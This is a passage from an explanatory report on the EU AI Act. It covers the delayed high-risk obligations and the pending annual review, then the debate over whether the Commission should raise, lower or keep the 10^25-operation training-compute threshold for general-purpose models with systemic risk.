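Some effects of the delay will last much longer, because systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A company that starts selling software for screening job applicants in mid-2027 can therefore keep selling the same version to private employers without meeting the high-risk duties. Under the original dates, it would have had to meet them from the start.

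Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported that critics saw the deal as a concession to large technology companies. Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Her colleague Michael McNamara said the law preserved the Act's structure and strengthened protections where possible.

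Parliament and the Council also rejected some of the Commission's proposals to loosen the Act. For example, they restored the duty to register systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

Campaigners who want another ban need a new law, which Parliament and the Council could also use to weaken other rules in the Act. A delegated act under Article 7 carries less of this risk because it can change only the use cases on the high-risk list.

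### The second annual review

The Commission does not appear to have published the second annual review by early December 2026. It said its next assessment was due in 2026 and that it would publish the findings once they were final, so the report may come later.

That assessment will have little more experience to draw on. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that enforcement of the original bans began on 2 August 2026, so there will be at most five months of evidence by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that member states discussed their experience with the prohibited practices at a meeting of the AI Board on 18 November. There will be no experience of enforcing the high-risk list before December 2027.

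## Keeping the compute threshold current

The Commission could revise the compute threshold just by replacing one number. France, Germany and some AI researchers have called for a revision. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have made one, leaving the threshold at 10^25 operations.

### What 10^25 operations measures

The threshold applies to the total number of calculations used to train a model, not to the speed of the computers. A company can reach it with many chips in a few weeks or with fewer chips in several months. In March 2025 the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros.

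A developer can estimate the total before training begins. Language models learn from tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a simple formula:

Training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

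Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 floating-point operations (6 × parameters × tokens), more than three times the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is roughly this size. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 operations with the same formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a more detailed calculation.

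Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the parameters used. The V3 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold.

The other way to estimate total compute is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the training time. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of peak speed, the training run would have passed the threshold in about 18 days. The two methods can differ by a factor of two when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, so they can give different answers on whether a model close to the threshold has passed it.

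### What happens when a model crosses it

The Act presumes that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model's provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse. If the model is open-source, the provider also loses its exemption from some documentation duties.

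A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. Under the European Commission's *Article 52* (consolidated text of July 2026), the provider must show that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties continue to apply until the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the arguments.

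### How far Article 51(3) binds the Commission

*Article 51* of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold and to supplement benchmarks and indicators only "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". It sets no deadline and no numerical trigger, such as a certain number of models above the threshold.

The Commission has described this power in different ways. In March 2025 it wrote that it "may update" the threshold, but in a later FAQ it said that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary". The FAQ is closer to the Act's text, which uses "shall". It also fits the recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, which says the threshold "should be adjusted over time", although recitals only help courts interpret a law and do not create duties of their own.

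A member state, Parliament or the Council could sue the Commission for failing to act. Sweden won such a case in 2015, when the EU's General Court held that the Commission had unlawfully failed to adopt delegated acts on chemicals that disrupt hormones. But that law set a deadline, which the Commission had missed. Under the AI Act, the claimant would have to prove that a change had become necessary, and the Commission could reply that experts disagree about whether the threshold should go up or down. Even if the claimant won, the court would not set the new threshold.

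The Commission can change the threshold's value, and it considers that it could also introduce additional thresholds. It could presumably add a benchmark score that indicates high-impact capabilities. It is less clear whether it could abolish the compute threshold, because Article 51(3) lets it "amend" thresholds and "supplement" benchmarks.

### Designating models below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model for the stricter tier on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII sets the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, capability test results, access to tools and number of users. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

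The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It does not appear to have published a list or designated any model by early December 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes receiving information from providers and holding technical discussions with them, but no designations. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces none either, although it reports that the scientific panel had recently met for the first time.

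A model above the compute threshold is in the stricter tier even without a designation, so the most advanced models can still be subject to its rules. But the Commission has yet to show how it would treat a capable model below the threshold.

### Whether to raise or lower the number

Two trends give reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions. Developers keep using more computation, so more models cross a fixed threshold. Better algorithms also let them reach a given capability with less computation, so a new model could fall below the threshold despite being as capable as an older model above it.

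The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that each year algorithmic efficiency triples and the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold. Erben and colleagues put growth in training compute at four- to fivefold a year.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation needed for the same capability | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Computation in the largest training run | 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |

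After two years, the threshold would have to fall to 1.1 × 10^24 to catch the original capability, or rise to 1.6 × 10^26, about 144 times the lower figure, to catch only the largest models. Whether to lower or raise it therefore depends largely on its purpose, which is the main source of the disagreement.

The Act focuses mainly on the largest models, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and requires the threshold to reflect the state of the art. But it also defines systemic risk by the harm a model could do, and a model that can help someone build a weapon does not become safer when a more capable one appears. It may become less of a concern if society develops defences, which is one reason Erben and colleagues give for raising the threshold over time.

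The main practical argument for raising the threshold is the number of models above it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train, and 22 more that it could not rule out. The list stops around the middle of 2025, so the current total is almost certainly higher. The count is also approximate, since Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision.

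Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have removed most of these models. Epoch AI gives a compute figure for 25 of them, and only two exceed 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The models below 10^26 include two from the French company Mistral, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position. They argued that the current threshold catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the regulator should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so the regulator could hardly use them to plan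 its staffing. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety.

If the Commission raised the threshold, it would probably have to raise it again within a few years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and that more than 200 would do so by 2030.

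A higher threshold would also exempt models much more capable than those the legislature had in mind. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. If efficiency had tripled every year since then, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations in March 2026 would match one trained with about 2.7 × 10^27 operations using 2023 methods, more than 100 times GPT-4's total. The presumption would not apply to that model if the threshold were 10^26.

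Lowering the threshold would bring in many old and unremarkable models along with the efficient new ones. Erben and colleagues therefore treat it as a last resort and prefer other tools for small but capable models. The obvious tool under the Act is designation, so the case for a higher threshold depends partly on whether the Commission is willing to designate such models.

### What training computation misses

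A threshold based on training compute becomes less informative when developers improve a model by other means. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, work through a problem at length before answering. This extra computation happens when someone uses the model, so it does not count towards the threshold, even if it lets the model solve problems it would otherwise get wrong.

Post-training, the further training that follows the main run, can also improve a model a great deal. The computation it uses counts toward the threshold but may barely change the total. If another company does the post-training, it normally counts as the provider of a new model under the Commission's guidelines only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. A company could therefore add almost 10^25 operations to a model that took 3 × 10^25 without taking on a provider's duties.

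Erben and colleagues acknowledged that the link between computation in the main training run and capability had weakened. They warned that post-training that uses little computation could make compute thresholds useless if it became the main source of progress, but saw no sign of this in 2025. They still considered training computation the best available measure before release, because developers can calculate it in advance and outsiders can check it. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends using training computation only to find models that deserve a closer look. Evaluating those models would then help determine which safeguards they need.

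Critics of compute thresholds argue that specialised biological models could be dangerous at a much smaller scale than chatbots. They cite models like ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024. It designs proteins and took about 10^24 operations to train. Epoch AI found no publicly disclosed biology model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

Lowering the threshold to 10^24 operations might not bring ESM3 into the stricter tier, because the tier covers only general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines allow exceptions, so the Commission could still argue that ESM3 is general-purpose, but it would have to establish this before it could designate the model. ESM3 shows that computation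 is a poor measure of biological risk, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

### The calls for a revision

In January 2025, France asked the Commission to update the threshold before the duties for general-purpose models began that August, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). France also called for a legislative pause so that the EU could concentrate on implementing the Act. A delegated act suited both aims because it could ease the rules without reopening the law.

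DeepSeek's success that month added to the pressure to change the threshold, but in a different direction. In Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier acknowledged that many models were probably above the threshold and that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less computation. He said the threshold should be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks, but did not commit the Commission to a number or a date.

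By July, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital law. In October the JRC (2025) announced a collection of six expert studies on general-purpose models, including the one that recommended 10^26.

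The review was still on the Commission's agenda in early 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed it among the year's priorities, while work on the systemic-risk criteria moved down the list. That order is awkward because better criteria would make it easier to designate the efficient models that a higher threshold would miss.

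Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* that, as of April, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold. Tens of models were expected to exceed it in the following months. Even a delegated act adopted in December 2026 could not take effect before about March 2027 unless Parliament and the Council both waived the rest of their objection period.

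### The case for leaving it alone

Developers need to know which rules will apply before they commit money to a training run. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers start planning the infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training, which itself typically takes 2 to 6 months. If the Commission lowered the threshold during this process, a company could face duties it had not budgeted for. If a company expected the Commission to raise the threshold, it might delay a release to avoid the duties.

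Developers would find it even harder to plan around a threshold that updates automatically. Erben and colleagues considered setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run, which would have put the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP after Grok-3. A developer's duties would then depend on how much computation its largest competitor used, and on whether that competitor disclosed it.

Erben and colleagues suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year, rather than yearly as the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted. The Commission could review it that often but could hardly change it each time, since the objection period for a single delegated act can last six months. To reduce surprises, Erben and colleagues also proposed publishing the likely range of future thresholds. That would address much of the concern about predictability without freezing the threshold.

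Providers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold, so supporters of the current number can also argue that it does not have to be exact. But both remedies require the AI Office to examine models one by one, and under the Act, challenges can succeed only in exceptional cases. If hundreds of ordinary models crossed 10^25, the Office would have to assess a large number of challenges, or many developers would have duties designed for the most advanced models.
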